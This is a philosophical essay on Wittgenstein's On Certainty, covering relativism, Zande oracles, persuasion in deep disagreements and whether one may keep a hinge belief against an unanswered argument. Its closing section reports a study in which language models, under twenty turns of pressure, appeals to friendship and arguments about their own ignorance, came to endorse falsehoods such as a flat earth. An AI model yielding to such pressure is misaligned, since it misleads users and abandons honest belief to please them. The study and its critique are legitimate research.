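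"Authority" can also mean two things. A criticism has authority in one sense if the other person has to accept it by his own standards, and the doctor's count of bacteria has no such authority with the villagers. In the other sense it has authority if it is correct, whichever practice it came from. The relativist has argued only that the criticism lacks authority in the first sense, but he needs to show that it lacks authority in the second. If his inference were valid, it would also count against the villagers' criticism of the doctor, which they make from within their own practice.

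Kusch also distinguishes the claim that there is no neutral way to evaluate different systems from the claim that all systems are equally correct. Someone who makes the second claim seems to be judging the systems from the neutral position that the first rules out, though many friends and opponents of relativism think the second follows naturally from the first.

A more cautious relativist declines to judge at all. Kusch calls this a "relativism of distance", Bernard Williams's term. The other person's way of thinking is so far from ours that we could not seriously consider adopting it, and words such as "justified" and "mistaken" seem out of place. Kusch finds this attitude in some of Wittgenstein's remarks about religion and magic, including those on the king who thinks the world began with him, but not in those about someone who denies a result of natural science. The attitude is reasonable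 towards people with whom we have nothing to settle, but the doctor would find it hard to maintain while the villagers were offering her child a drink.

One can also be too optimistic about combat. Kusch reports that Coliva and Pritchard think all cultures must share some hinges, which people can always use to resolve their disagreements rationally. He objects that two people may agree that the earth exists and that 2 + 2 = 4 without being any nearer to settling a religious dispute. He is right, because what two people share can help settle a dispute only if it bears on the question, as the eleven sick people bear on the question about the well.

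### Winch and the Azande

Whether the doctor's position or the referee's is the better model depends on whether the oracle and the physicist serve the same purpose. Wittgenstein stipulates that they do, since his people consult the oracle *instead of* the physicist. Real oracles may serve a different purpose. The best-known example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa and published his study of their witchcraft and oracles in 1937.

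To consult the most important Zande oracle, someone gives a substance called *benge* to a fowl and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether Prince Ndoruma put bad medicine in the roof of his hut. He says beforehand which answer the fowl's death will mean. He then checks the answer with a second fowl, reversing the meaning of death and survival.

Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande no less logical than Europeans. He said that he had never investigated why it rains, and had picked up his belief in natural causes from his society, just as a Zande picks up a belief in magic. But he added that only the scientific belief agrees with objective reality. Winch, in *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish translation of his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society", accepts everything except this last claim. Winch argues that to compare both practices with reality, Evans-Pritchard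 would need an idea of reality that belonged to neither of them. He instead uses the scientific idea, which is fair only if magic is a kind of science.

Winch says that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent of them, and that giving this up would lead to an extreme relativism full of paradoxes. But he argues that the checking takes different forms. When God rebukes Job for losing sight of His reality, Job has not made the sort of mistake that an experiment could correct. Winch also allows that some magical beliefs are irrational. A black mass, for example, borrows its sense from the real Mass and is irrational by the Church's own standards.

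According to Winch, the Azande do not use their notions of witchcraft to gain "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world" (quoted in *Synopsis of Winch*). A Zande whose granary collapses knows as well as anyone that termites have eaten the supports. He appeals to witchcraft to explain why this misfortune came to *him*. If the Azande consult the oracle only about that question, its answers do not conflict with a scientific explanation of the collapse, and a scientist has nothing to combat.

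Mounce (1973), in a reply also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, thinks Winch's argument about reality is sound but proves only that magic *may* have its own standards. To find out whether it does, one has to look at what the Azande do. Winch says they do not treat the oracle's answers as predictions, since they go on consulting it whatever happens. But when an answer turns out false, they explain that the *benge* was bad, the operator was unclean, or sorcery interfered. Mounce asks why they would need such explanations if they had not expected the answer to be true.

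Mounce finds the second fowl equally telling. Using it is like checking the reliability of a witness, and makes sense only if the Azande want to know something independent of the oracle, namely whether Ndoruma did what they would describe as casting a spell. For contrast, he describes a scene in Tolstoy in which Caucasian tribesmen, surrounded by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and bind themselves together with leather thongs. They don't expect this to save them, and nobody could refute them by pointing out that they died.

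Mounce has the stronger argument about the poison oracle, but it doesn't follow that every Zande ritual competes with our science. Hertzberg (2017), in *Giving Hostages to Irrationality?*, recalls Winch's suggestion that the Zande harvest rites are an occasion for the people to contemplate together how much they depend on the crops, rather than poor farming technique. Hertzberg observes that such rites seem to have a purpose, because they express urgent practical concerns, yet seem badly designed to achieve it. He also agrees with Winch that two statements may look contradictory without being so. Before deciding that Genesis and Darwin exclude each other, for example, one has to find out what people are doing with each.

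So the critic has to ask what this person wants from his oracle on this occasion. Kusch adds that the Azande consult oracles chiefly about matters where firm evidence is hard to get, such as adultery and the causes of illness and death. A physicist could say little about many of these questions.

### A physicist and an oracle's client

A man wants to lay a log across a stream and drive his ox-cart over it. A physicist is staying in the village.

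"The oracle says this log will carry my cart," he tells her.

"It won't. It's too thin for a gap that wide."

"Too thin by your sums. I don't go by sums."

"Then pile stones on it until they weigh as much as the cart, and see what happens."

He does, and the log breaks. "The poison must have been stale," he says.

"Perhaps it was. How many logs has the oracle approved for you?"

"Five, counting this one. Three have broken."

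"You could put stones on the next one before you take the ox over, whatever the oracle says."

He looks at the ox. "All right. And you can do your sums first, to save me carrying stones." He sits down on the bank. "My brother was on the first log when it broke. The oracle told me that our cousin had wished him dead."

"The log broke because it was rotten."

"I know it was rotten. Six people had crossed it that morning. I asked why it broke under *him*."

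"That was chance. There's nothing more to find out."

"So you can't answer my question, and the oracle can."

"How would you know if the oracle had got it wrong?"

"I'd ask again with another fowl."

"That's just superstition."

"And you would bury your brother without asking who hated him," he says.

The physicist did well on the subject of logs because she did not have to defend physics. The client wanted his cart to get across, and both of them could see that the log had broken. Blaming the poison might have protected the oracle's reputation, but the client would still have lost the ox. She did not talk him out of trusting the oracle, and he may conclude only that it is unreliable about logs.

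When they came to the brother's death, they no longer agreed about what an answer should do. She wanted an explanation she could test on other logs, and he wanted to know whom to hold responsible. A pile of stones could not settle that disagreement, and they soon condemned each other, as §611 describes. She may still be right that the cousin's ill will did not break the log, even though she has not given the client a reason he accepts.

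Pointing out what people lose by a practice works as a criticism only if they mind the loss. Wittgenstein imagined people who price wood by the area of ground that a pile covers, whatever its height. Kusch points out that we could easily exploit them by trading a low pile for a high one that covers the same area. Noticing how much wood they were losing might not convince them that they were making a mistake, since, as Wittgenstein remarked in a lecture, there is nothing wrong with giving wood away. Boghossian suggests that these people merely mean something different by "a lot of wood", in which case they don't contradict us. Kusch replies that their practice leads them to act in ways that conflict with ours, whatever they mean by the words.

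If the client now sets out to punish his cousin, the physicist has a reason to keep arguing besides convincing him. The cousin may want her help, and the neighbours or a court may listen to her. Putnam asks what decent person wouldn't combat a practice that involved ordeal by fire, and few people would wait for its defenders to agree before trying to stop it. But she then needs to justify interfering as well as her claim about the log. Physics can support that claim, but her reason for interfering is that the client may be about to hurt an innocent man.

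## Persuasion where shared reasons run out

The physicist and the oracle's client could settle whether a log would carry a cart, but neither had a reason about the brother's death that the other would accept. §612 suggests that they might have tried persuasion before they condemned each other. Wittgenstein says there that persuasion comes at the end of reasons, so a persuader in this sense has already argued and found that her arguments get no further. He says hardly anything about what she does next, except to tell us to think of missionaries. The example is troubling because missionaries have made converts with gifts and soldiers as well as sermons and schools.

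### The word *Überredung*

The German word for persuasion in §612 is *Überredung*. It comes from *reden*, to talk, and the verb *überreden* means to talk someone into something. German speakers usually contrast it with *überzeugen*, to convince. A woman can convince her friend that a party is on Friday by showing him the invitation, but if he would rather stay at home and she coaxes him into going, she has talked him into it. Kant draws the line more strictly in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where a conviction has a ground valid for anyone who can reason, while a persuasion has its ground only in the make-up of the person who holds it.

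In §3, Wittgenstein uses a noun formed from *überzeugen* for looking more closely to find out whether there is a hand there. Hacker translates it as "making sure". English "persuade" covers both *überzeugen* and *überreden*, the verb behind "persuasion" in §612, since we also say that the evidence persuaded a jury. An English reader of §612 can therefore miss how far Wittgenstein has moved from giving grounds.

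Wittgenstein does not keep "convince" and "persuade" strictly apart. In §92 he writes that the simplicity of a view can *convince* us of it, and in §262 he speaks only of "a kind of" persuasion. The word "persuasion" does not imply trickery either. Godden and Brenner (2010), in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, quote a lecture in which he said that he was engaged in persuasion himself and was "in a sense making propaganda for one style of thinking", and he presumably did not think he was tricking his students.

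### An aeroplane, a king and a fifty-year-old earth

Hertzberg, drawing on Winch, describes two ways in which something can puzzle us. In one, we lack a piece of information. A stranger watches people put up a fence beside a road, and because it encloses nothing, he can't see the point until someone tells him that it keeps snow from drifting on to the road in winter. In the other, someone can't find the girl hidden among the branches in a puzzle picture, though he already has every line of the drawing in front of him and only has to see the lines differently.

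The people in §671 who know nothing about flying are in the stranger's position. Their visitor gives them reasons by describing how he came. They know what it is to travel, so once they hear that he sat by a window and watched the land go past, they can work out why he could hardly be wrong. (Wittgenstein adds that he could have been wrong if someone had packed him in a box.) Even after hearing the description, they may think that he dreamed the journey or that magic made him imagine it.

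The king of §92 is more like the person looking at the puzzle picture. Wittgenstein doubts that Moore could prove to the king that the world is older than he is, but allows that Moore might convert him. This would be a special kind of conversion, in which the king came to look at the world differently. Wittgenstein adds that simplicity or symmetry sometimes brings people over to a view, and that they then say something like "That's how it must be".

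Suppose Moore shows the king that the palace steps are worn hollow, that an oak in the garden has two hundred rings, and that several old men remember his grandfather's funeral. The king answers that the steps came into being already worn, the oak already had its rings, and the old men began life with their memories in place. Moore can't refute any of this. He can only point out that the king needs a new explanation for everything he looks at, whereas Moore needs just one, that all these things are older than the king. This comparison might persuade the king without teaching him anything new about the steps.

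Whether Moore has given the king a reason depends on how the king judges other matters. If two grooms tell him different stories about a missing horse, and he believes the one whose story needs fewer coincidences, Moore can ask why he doesn't judge the oak the same way. That would be an ordinary argument from a standard the king already uses. If he gives simplicity no weight anywhere, a simpler account can attract him but gives him no reason to believe it. Seeing something in a new way also doesn't guarantee seeing it correctly. The girl really is in the drawing, but people also see faces in clouds, where there are none.

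In §262 Wittgenstein describes persuasion through teaching. He imagines a man who grew up in quite special circumstances and believes the earth came into being fifty years ago because his teachers told him so. We might instruct him that it has existed for a long time, and in doing so we would be trying to give him our world-picture. Godden and Brenner compare another late remark, about a child who asks his grandparents whether the earth was really there before they were born. The grandparents say "Yes, of course!", knowing that no single piece of instruction would answer him and that he will have to pick up the whole picture gradually.

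Some of this instruction can still consist of reasons. If the man meets a woman of seventy who tells him about her schooldays, he has a reason to doubt his teachers, provided he trusts other people's memories as we do. But his teachers may also have told him that everyone over fifty came into being fully grown, with false memories of a childhood. Her story then gives him no reason to doubt them until he has given up much else that he believes. We could tell him only that he will think as we do if he learns more, which predicts what he will think but gives him no reason to believe anything about the earth.

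### Can argument settle a deep disagreement?

Robert Fogelin found a more general claim in these remarks of Wittgenstein's. In his 1985 article "The Logic of Deep Disagreements", he argued that people who quarrel about abortion, or about quotas for disadvantaged groups, may disagree about the framework within which each gives reasons. Such disagreements, he wrote, "undercut the conditions essential to arguing", so no argument can resolve them and only non-rational persuasion is left. Lugg replied that what two people agree on at the start does not dictate where their discussion will end.

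Rodrigues and Silva (2025) argue in *É possível ser otimista sobre desacordos profundos?* that whether such disputes leave any room for hope depends largely on what one takes a hinge to be. Philosophers who place hinges outside the reach of evidence and justification tend to agree with Fogelin. If Moyal-Sharrock is right that a hinge is neither true nor false, for instance, there is no truth about it for the two sides to discover. On Wright's view, each side may start out entitled to its hinge, but either can lose that entitlement when contrary evidence turns up, so argument can do some good. Rodrigues and Silva are moderate optimists. They think a speaker can make progress if she pays close attention to the other person's world-picture and values.

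Fogelin goes further than §612. Wittgenstein says there that reasons come to an end, but not that they are useless before that point or that whatever comes afterwards must be irrational.

### Winning someone over to a new concept

Godden and Brenner accept that deep disagreements differ from ordinary ones but deny that only non-rational methods remain. They borrow Hacker's comparison of ordinary disagreements to disputes about a measurement, and of deep ones to disputes about which measure to use. The people who price wood by the area of ground it covers are using a different measure, not measuring badly. Changing what they do would require winning them over to a different concept of the quantity of wood. Godden and Brenner call this "rational persuasion", meaning speech that leads someone to adopt a new concept, mostly through analogies.

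One of their cases is a story that the philosopher John Wisdom told about his own education, which appears in the notes of Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures on mathematics. As a boy he thought that 3 × 0 must be 3, because to multiply three things by nothing is not to multiply them at all, which leaves three. His tutor did not pull rank. He set out a series:

- 3 × 3 is three threes, or 3 + 3 + 3.
- 3 × 2 is two threes, or 3 + 3.
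- 3 × 1 is one three, or 3.
- So, by analogy, 3 × 0 is no threes, or 0.

The tutor let the boy see how 3 × 0 = 0 fits into the rest of what he was learning, rather than showing that he had miscalculated. He could also have argued from arithmetic the boy already accepted. Since 1 + 0 = 1, 3 × (1 + 0) = 3. But if we multiply the 1 and the 0 separately and add the results, the boy's rule that 3 × 0 = 3 gives 3 + 3 = 6. A stubborn boy could answer that we may not multiply separately when one of the numbers is 0. He would avoid contradiction, but his arithmetic would be clumsier, and the tutor would have to persuade him that he doesn't want such an exception.

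The other case concerns the followers of Pythagoras, who recognised only whole numbers and their ratios as numbers. If the two short sides of a right-angled triangle are each 1 unit long, the longest side is the square root of 2, which no ratio of whole numbers equals. This can be proved, so anyone who accepted Greek geometry had to accept it. But the proof leaves open whether the square root of 2 is a *number*. In its favour, it measures a line, lies between 1.4 and 1.5, and can be used in calculations. Against it, one can't count with it or write it as a ratio. Godden and Brenner imagine the Pythagoreans weighing such likenesses and differences. In their view, someone who refuses to extend the concept may be rigid or unimaginative, but he isn't mistaken.

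These cases show that persuasion can consist of openly pointing things out to someone. They are easy cases, though, because the tutor and the boy both wanted to calculate, and the Pythagoreans already used numbers to measure lines. Moore and the king may share no such purpose. The account also fits the square root of 2 better than it fits the age of the earth. Mathematicians could decide to call the root a number, but the age of the palace oak doesn't depend on what the king decides. If he comes to date oaks as we do, he will find out that it was already old when he was born.

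### Pritchard's side-on route

Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, worries that persuasion at the end of reasons would have to work by coercion or bribery. He thinks a speaker can usually avoid both by approaching the hinge "side-on". On his view, all of a person's particular hinges express one general commitment, that she is not radically and fundamentally mistaken in her beliefs. Which hinges express it depends on what else she believes. For example, a person brought up in China is as certain that she speaks Chinese as an English person is that he speaks English. So if a person's other beliefs change, her hinges may change too, and those other beliefs can change for good reasons. Two people who understand each other at all must also share many beliefs and hinges, and the speaker can start from those.

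In *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, Wee (2025) considers how persuasion might work with someone who believes that the earth is flat. Such a person might gradually stop holding that hinge as she learned about things like eclipses and satellite navigation.

She begins by asking him what he trusts. He says he believes what he can see for himself and what people he knows have seen. He accepts clocks and rulers. He also trusts his cousin, who flew from Sydney to Santiago last year.

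Without mentioning the shape of the earth, the speaker asks him how long the flight took, and he says about thirteen hours. She then asks him to measure the route on his own map, which has the North Pole in the middle and Antarctica round the edge. It comes to more than 25,000 kilometres. He does the division himself and finds that the aeroplane must have flown at nearly 2,000 kilometres an hour. He knows that airliners go about half as fast, because he has flown between cities he has also driven between.

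He concludes that whoever drew the map got the southern oceans wrong. The speaker doesn't object, because he has changed a belief for a good reason. She asks him to draw a better map. Whenever he shortens the southern distances, he has to alter northern ones he has driven himself. He may work at this for months and meanwhile learn why the earth's shadow on the moon is always round. One day, when he wants to plan a trip, he reaches for a globe, though she never asked him to accept that the earth is round.

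He can do the same to her. "How much of this have you checked?" he asks, and she has to admit that she took the shape of the earth from a schoolbook. She may come away less sure of some other things in the book. Pritchard counts the possibility that both parties may change as a merit of the method.

Each step was an ordinary argument, so the neighbour never reached the point where shared reasons run out. We therefore learn more from the method about how to postpone the need for persuasion than about how persuasion works.

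Wee objects that the method relies too much on the assumption that the other person is merely ignorant. Lee McIntyre, who has talked with many flat-earthers, reported that "they weren't reasoning about evidence in a scientific way". The neighbour might have said that the airline drugs its passengers and puts the clocks back. The speaker avoided this by using only kinds of evidence the neighbour already accepted, which is probably the best way to use the method. If he rejects even his cousin's word as soon as it threatens his belief that the earth is flat, she has no evidence to start from. Pritchard would call this a practical obstacle, and he grants that some people are too attached to their world-picture to let their beliefs change. But if the obstacle is the neighbour's idea of evidence rather than his stubbornness, it is the problem that worried Fogelin.

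### Wee on running into a concept's limits

Wee traces deep disagreements to concepts that people can't reason without, such as evidence and fairness. Nobody can prove that their own concept of evidence is the right one, because they would have to use some concept of evidence to do it.

His example is a vaccine sceptic who has heard of children who showed the first signs of autism shortly after a jab. The same stories may unsettle a young researcher, but she lets her colleagues correct her. Two doctors may disagree about how much weight individual cases deserve compared with statistics. The sceptic goes further than any of them, because she treats the child who fell silent after the jab as the model of what evidence is. "If this is not evidence, then what is?" she asks. If large studies find no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, she concludes that the studies must have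 missed something.

According to Wee, people give up such a concept when they meet situations where it is inadequate, which make them aware of a need they had neglected or had not known about. He imagines a policymaker who opposes quotas in universities and changes her mind after a long study of her country's history and many conversations with people it has harmed. A politician who favours quotas may change her mind after repeated questioning by people who have lost places because of them. Arguments may prepare for such a change but rarely bring it about alone, and no one can simply decide to have a new concept. Wee still calls the change rational, and points out that ordinary changes of heart happen in much the same way. For example, two politicians who agree on a policy but not on how fast to introduce it may reach agreement after talking to voters, without either refuting the other.

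A persuader could therefore introduce the sceptic to a mother whose son missed his vaccination appointment because of a cold and fell silent that same week. This is one more individual case, and the sceptic respects those. It may lead her to ask how often children of that age show the first signs without a jab. She can't answer that without counting, so she would then have a use for the statistics she had dismissed.

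The account's weakness is that vivid experiences can lead people either way. As Wee himself says, someone may form the sceptic's concept of evidence because she believes she has watched a vaccine harm a person she loves. She too encountered something that her old way of thinking seemed unable to handle. So an experience that changes someone's mind doesn't necessarily change it for the better. With vaccines, one can at least test what the new concept leads people to expect. Wee admits that no such test exists for fairness, and thinks this makes moral disagreements harder to resolve.

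### Missionaries, manipulation and force

A persuader who can change how people see things can also abuse that ability. Godden and Brenner find a more attractive picture of the missionary in a remark of Wittgenstein's from about 1947. Wittgenstein says that instruction in a faith would have to describe a way of assessing one's life and also appeal to the pupil's conscience. It would be as though someone first let the pupil see that his situation was hopeless and then showed him a means of rescue, until he ran to it of his own accord. Godden and Brenner add that such a missionary need not use bribes, conditioning or sophistry, though the reasons he gives will be more like motives than evidence.

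The words "of my own accord" are important. If a missionary gives rice only to the baptised, or arrives with soldiers, the villagers have a reason to come to church but none to see the world differently. They may go on believing what they always did. Manipulation is harder to recognise, because it can produce sincere converts. Suppose the preacher pays a stranger to throw away his crutches during the sermon. The villagers believe willingly, but they would stop if they found out about the payment. Wisdom's tutor, by contrast, could have told the boy exactly what he was doing, and the series would have worked just as well. A persuader can therefore ask herself whether her method would still work if her hearer knew about it.

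The test is useful but incomplete. A preacher can openly frighten people with descriptions of hell and still leave them too frightened to think. Wittgenstein's own description needs care here, because letting a man see that his situation is hopeless is different from making him feel hopeless so that he will want the rescue, and the preacher himself may not be sure which he is doing.

Small children can't apply the test. In §107 Wittgenstein observes that one can teach a child to believe in God, or that there is none, and the child will then be able to give apparently telling grounds for whichever it was taught. A missionary therefore can't defend his school by pointing out how well its pupils argue for what they learned there, because they would have argued equally well for the opposite if they had been taught it. Godden and Brenner distinguish training, which comes before a child can give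 reasons, from persuasion, which can involve reasoning of a kind. Every child needs training, so it can't be wrong in itself. It becomes indoctrination when the teacher also trains the child to regard any later doubt as wicked or stupid. The history teacher who listened to the question about the volcano did not do this, even though he was short with the question about the earth.

People can bully with arguments as well as with other methods. In an unpublished lecture, "Reason and Persuasion", which Hertzberg quotes, Winch criticises the picture of logic as machinery that does our reasoning for us. Elsewhere he speaks of the impression that logic is "taking us by the throat". Hertzberg illustrates this with a scene from Väinö Linna's novel *Under the North Star*. A tenant farmer called Koskela has drained a swamp on church land with the old vicar's permission, and the new vicar's wife wants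 the land back. Her husband protests that Koskela has a kind of property right in what he cleared. She asks whether he cleared the vicarage's own fields himself, and says that if he didn't, he must find whoever did and hand the fields over at once.

This reasoning is not obviously bad, but it works only if "a kind of right" means a legal right, and the vicar meant something more like a moral claim. He could have said, "I didn't mean it that way." Hertzberg remarks that nobody can say this about the figures in a sum, but that it is a proper reply in ordinary argument. That reply doesn't allow a speaker to mean whatever suits him, since Winch distinguishes someone who makes things up as he goes along from someone who sticks to his commitments. But the vicar can see that his wife has made up her mind, and he is choking with emotion. She has given him a reason and left him little room to answer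 it. Wisdom's tutor offered only an analogy, but the boy could question it for as long as he liked.

### Does a persuader give up responsibility for her claims?

Brandom holds that a speaker is responsible for defending what she asserts, which suggests a further objection. Suppose Moore tells the king that the earth is very old, fails to show that he is entitled to say so, and then announces that they have come to the end of reasons. He seems to have kept his claim while dropping the responsibility to defend it. A sect leader who predicts that the world will end next June could also tell his followers that they have come to the end of reasons.

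The objection is right that the announcement gives the king no ground for anything. Moore can also seldom know that it is true. Adams, whom Godden and Brenner discuss, argues that nobody can tell in advance whether a disagreement is deep, and that the only way to find out is to keep arguing as though it were not. Godden and Brenner have more sympathy with Campolo, who recommends caution because a person who happens to succeed this way will mistake his luck for skill. Adams's advice is better for a conversation, because arguing too long only wastes Moore's time, while if he stops too soon he may never bring up the grooms and the missing horse.

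But Moore doesn't have to make the announcement. Wittgenstein asks in §612 how far reasons go with a particular man, and Moore may be able to defend to a geologist a claim that he can't defend to the king. He can keep answering the king's questions, admit that he has proved nothing to him, and invite him to try looking at the oak and the steps the other way. He then hasn't given up his responsibility, even though he can't discharge it to the king's satisfaction. He is worse off with the hinge that geologists themselves rely on, that the earth existed in the past, because he has nothing more certain to offer anyone in support of it. He can still be honest about that. If the king comes round, Moore should tell him which parts of the new picture rest on evidence that the king can now examine, and which parts the king has simply come to find natural.

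## Keeping or giving up a hinge one cannot defend

Moore wanted to change the king's mind, but people also meet arguments against their own hinges. Sometimes a speaker studies such an argument, finds nothing wrong with it and still doesn't believe its conclusion. She can say, "I cannot answer your argument, and I still hold this." Her opponent may think she is refusing to admit defeat. The reply is often a good one, but a sect leader can use it too, so the speaker needs to know when it is warranted and when she should give up the hinge.

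### Support for the reply in *On Certainty*

In §512 Wittgenstein asks what would happen if one had to change one's opinion even on the most fundamental things. It seems to him that one doesn't have to, and that this "is just what their being 'fundamental' is". By itself, this remark would let anyone keep any belief by declaring it fundamental.

He gives more of a reason in §516. If something happened that made him doubt his own name, he says, something would also make the grounds for that doubt seem doubtful, so he could decide to keep his old belief. Suppose a clerk tells Ruth Adler that his records list her as Jane Cole. Ruth has a passport, forty years of letters and a mother who calls her Ruth. The clerk has probably opened the wrong file, and she can reasonably think so before anyone has found out what went wrong.

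In §657 Wittgenstein adds that people like him, who have overwhelming evidence for their names, are not being thoughtless when they treat them as incontrovertible. He calls evidence overwhelming exactly when we "do not need to give way before any contrary evidence". But nobody can use this definition to recognise such evidence, and a stubborn man will think he has it. Wittgenstein also says only that he *could* decide to keep his belief, and in §517 he immediately wonders whether something might happen that would make even the most certain thing unacceptable to him.

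### The comparison of certainty

The clerk had a record to show Ruth. A philosopher may have no new facts at all, only premises that she finds hard to reject. In 1908, for example, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. One can turn his argument against the earth's past:

1. If the earth existed long before I was born, time is real.
2. If time is real, events change from future to present to past.
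3. If events change in this way, every event is future, present and past.
4. No event can be more than one of these.
5. There are events.

It follows that the earth did not exist long before I was born. The obvious objection is that no event is future, present and past *at the same time*. McTaggart replied that this objection relies on the notion of time it is meant to defend.

"So which premise is false?" asks Ruth's friend, who has just taken her through it.

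"I don't know. I'd bet on the third, but not very much."

"You said you found it likely."

"I find each of them likely. But they can't all be true, because the earth was here before I was."

"That's what I've just disproved."

"I'm much surer of it than I am that all five of those are right. I can't answer your argument, and I still hold this."

Philosophers call this a Moorean reply, and simple arithmetic shows that Ruth is being consistent. Suppose her confidence that the earth existed long before her birth is 0.999. She must then give the conclusion of the argument a probability of at most 0.001. The premises together entail the conclusion, so the probability that all five are true is also at most 0.001, and the probability that at least one is false is at least 0.999. That probability can't be greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. If the premises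 have the probabilities p₁ to p₅, then:

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + (1 − p₄) + (1 − p₅) ≥ 0.999

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ ≤ 4.001

Their average is therefore at most about 0.80, and Ruth has to doubt at least one premise to that extent. She doesn't have to know which. If exactly one of five people took a key, and nothing points to any of them, then each of them is 80 per cent likely to be innocent, although one is certainly guilty. Ruth may be in a similar position with the premises. (If the premises were equally likely and independent of one another, she could give each of them only about 0.25.)

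If a valid argument has only one premise, Ruth can give that premise a probability of at most 0.001, but if it has a hundred, their probabilities can average 0.99. A long valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion even though each premise looks nearly certain.

But the arithmetic doesn't show that Ruth should keep the hinge. Suppose she had started from the premises and found each of them 95 per cent likely. The probability that at least one is false would then be at most 0.25, so she could assign the earth's past a probability of no more than 0.25. She can't coherently hold both sets of opinions, but coherence doesn't determine which she should give up. The sect leader could also assign a probability of 0.999 to his date for the end of the world and reject a premise of every argument against it.

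Ruth therefore needs a reason to trust her confidence in the hinge more than her confidence in the premises, and in this case she has one. She formed her opinions about tense this afternoon, and philosophers have disagreed about the subject for more than a century. If she gave up her belief in a past before her birth, she would also have to give up most of her other beliefs, including that McTaggart published his argument in 1908.

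Some hinge theorists would reject the number 0.999. On Moyal-Sharrock's view, a hinge is neither true nor false, so it has no probability of being true. Wittgenstein denies that certainty is a point that some things come closer to than others (§56). He says that once people have checked a calculation over and over, nobody can still call it only very probable on the grounds that an error may have slipped in. If someone then seemed to discover an error, we could just as well suspect an error in the discovery (§650).

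Johnson, in *Deep Disagreement, Hinge Commitments, and Intellectual Humility*, attributes to Pritchard the principle that grounds for doubting something must be more certain, for the person concerned, than the thing she is to doubt. Nothing is more certain to her than her hinges, so nothing can give her grounds to doubt them. This deals with McTaggart quickly, perhaps too quickly. The principle only compares certainties, but if we translate maximal certainty into a probability of 1, a person who updates by conditionalisation can never lower it, whatever she learns. Someone that certain in 1951 that nobody could reach the moon would have had to remain certain of it in August 1969.

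### Fantl on arguments one knows to be misleading

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that someone like Ruth can be more than consistent, because she can still *know* something after spending a long time with an argument against it, finding it compelling and failing to expose any flaw. If she does still know it, she also knows that the argument is misleading. Fantl says she then shouldn't approach it with an open mind, because she shouldn't be willing to lose confidence over an argument she knows to be misleading.

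A well-known algebra trick seems to prove that 1 = 2, but one of its steps is a disguised division by zero. A pupil who can't find that step still knows that 1 is not 2, and it would be silly for him to become even slightly less sure.

More surprisingly, Fantl holds that a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. A specialist who finds no flaw in an argument has more reason to worry than a beginner, because he could have expected to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose that Ruth, a beginner, initially gives an argument a 0.001 probability of being sound, and that she would miss a flaw 95 times in 100. If she finds none, that probability rises only to about 0.00105. A specialist with the same starting probability who would miss a flaw only 5 times in 100 should raise it to about 0.02, nearly twenty times what it was.

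But a man who has never studied biology can't find a flaw in the case for evolution either. He thinks he knows that evolution is false, so he will take Fantl's advice, even though it is meant only for people who actually know that what they reject is false.

Saul Kripke raised a puzzle in a 1972 lecture that makes this more pressing. Suppose Ruth knows that the library shuts at eight, because she has read the notice on the door. She can then work out that any evidence that it shuts earlier is misleading, and it seems she should disregard evidence she knows to be misleading. So she may apparently decide now to ignore anything anyone ever tells her about the library's closing time, which is absurd.

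Gilbert Harman replied in *Thought* (1973) that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a librarian tells Ruth that the notice is out of date, she no longer knows that the library shuts at eight, even if the librarian is mistaken. She therefore no longer knows that the librarian's statement is misleading, and has no right to ignore it because of what she knew before.

Harman's reply is convincing about the library. It is compatible with Fantl's cases, because some evidence, such as the trick argument that 1 = 2, doesn't destroy knowledge. But it does count against deciding in advance to dismiss every future argument. When Ruth tells her friend that she still holds her hinge, she has compared this argument with what she already believes, but she hasn't committed herself to dismissing the next one.

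Fantl also thinks that Ruth should sometimes not discuss such an argument, because discussing it with a closed mind can be manipulative or ineffective. McCormick (2024) answers in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that closed-minded discussion can be fruitful without deceiving anyone in an objectionable way. Ruth's reply supports McCormick, because she can tell her friend that she won't stop believing in the past and then spend the evening with him looking for the false premise. Philosophers have learned a lot about tense from McTaggart in this way.

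### An experiment on language models

An experiment on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suggests how a reasoner fares without this reply. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models on five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is round, that the theory of evolution is true, that people have landed on the moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They admit that the Madrid proposition is not a hinge, and say they included it as a well-established fact on which less depends. They tested eight models from October 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and eight successors from February 2026.

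In each dialogue the user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model rejected it. The user then posed a sequence of twenty challenges in the same conversation, so the model's earlier concessions remained in the context. Sokol and colleagues ran every dialogue five times. The challenges contained no evidence about the earth or the moon. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a system trained on text can't know anything. The user also exploited points the model had conceded and criticised its way of arguing. A model counted as giving way only if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, not if it just sounded less certain.

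All sixteen models gave way on at least one path. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust worked on all eight. Some of the newer ones resisted these appeals, pointed out inconsistencies in what the user wanted, and were readier to let the conversation fail than to agree. They gave way later, usually after conceding a general point about their own knowledge and then applying it to arithmetic or the shape of the earth. According to Sokol and colleagues, the models held their position until they ran out of rebuttals.

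Sokol and colleagues also report that no model that gave way kept its commitment while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument. This is nearly true by definition, since a model that did this would not have counted as giving way. Challengers sometimes accuse the model of conceding the theory while keeping everything that matters in practice, so some models had probably tried something like Ruth's reply a few turns earlier. But none stuck to it reliably.

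The results don't show how often this happens. Sokol and colleagues count a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five runs, so a model that held firm in four runs gets the same score as one that gave way in all five. They also don't separate endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement. They say in one place that the dialogues ran for all twenty turns, and in another that each dialogue stopped once the model gave way. Some models may only have been playing along, although the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers. They expect people to concede the argument but keep the commitment more often than models do, but they didn't test any people. The companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

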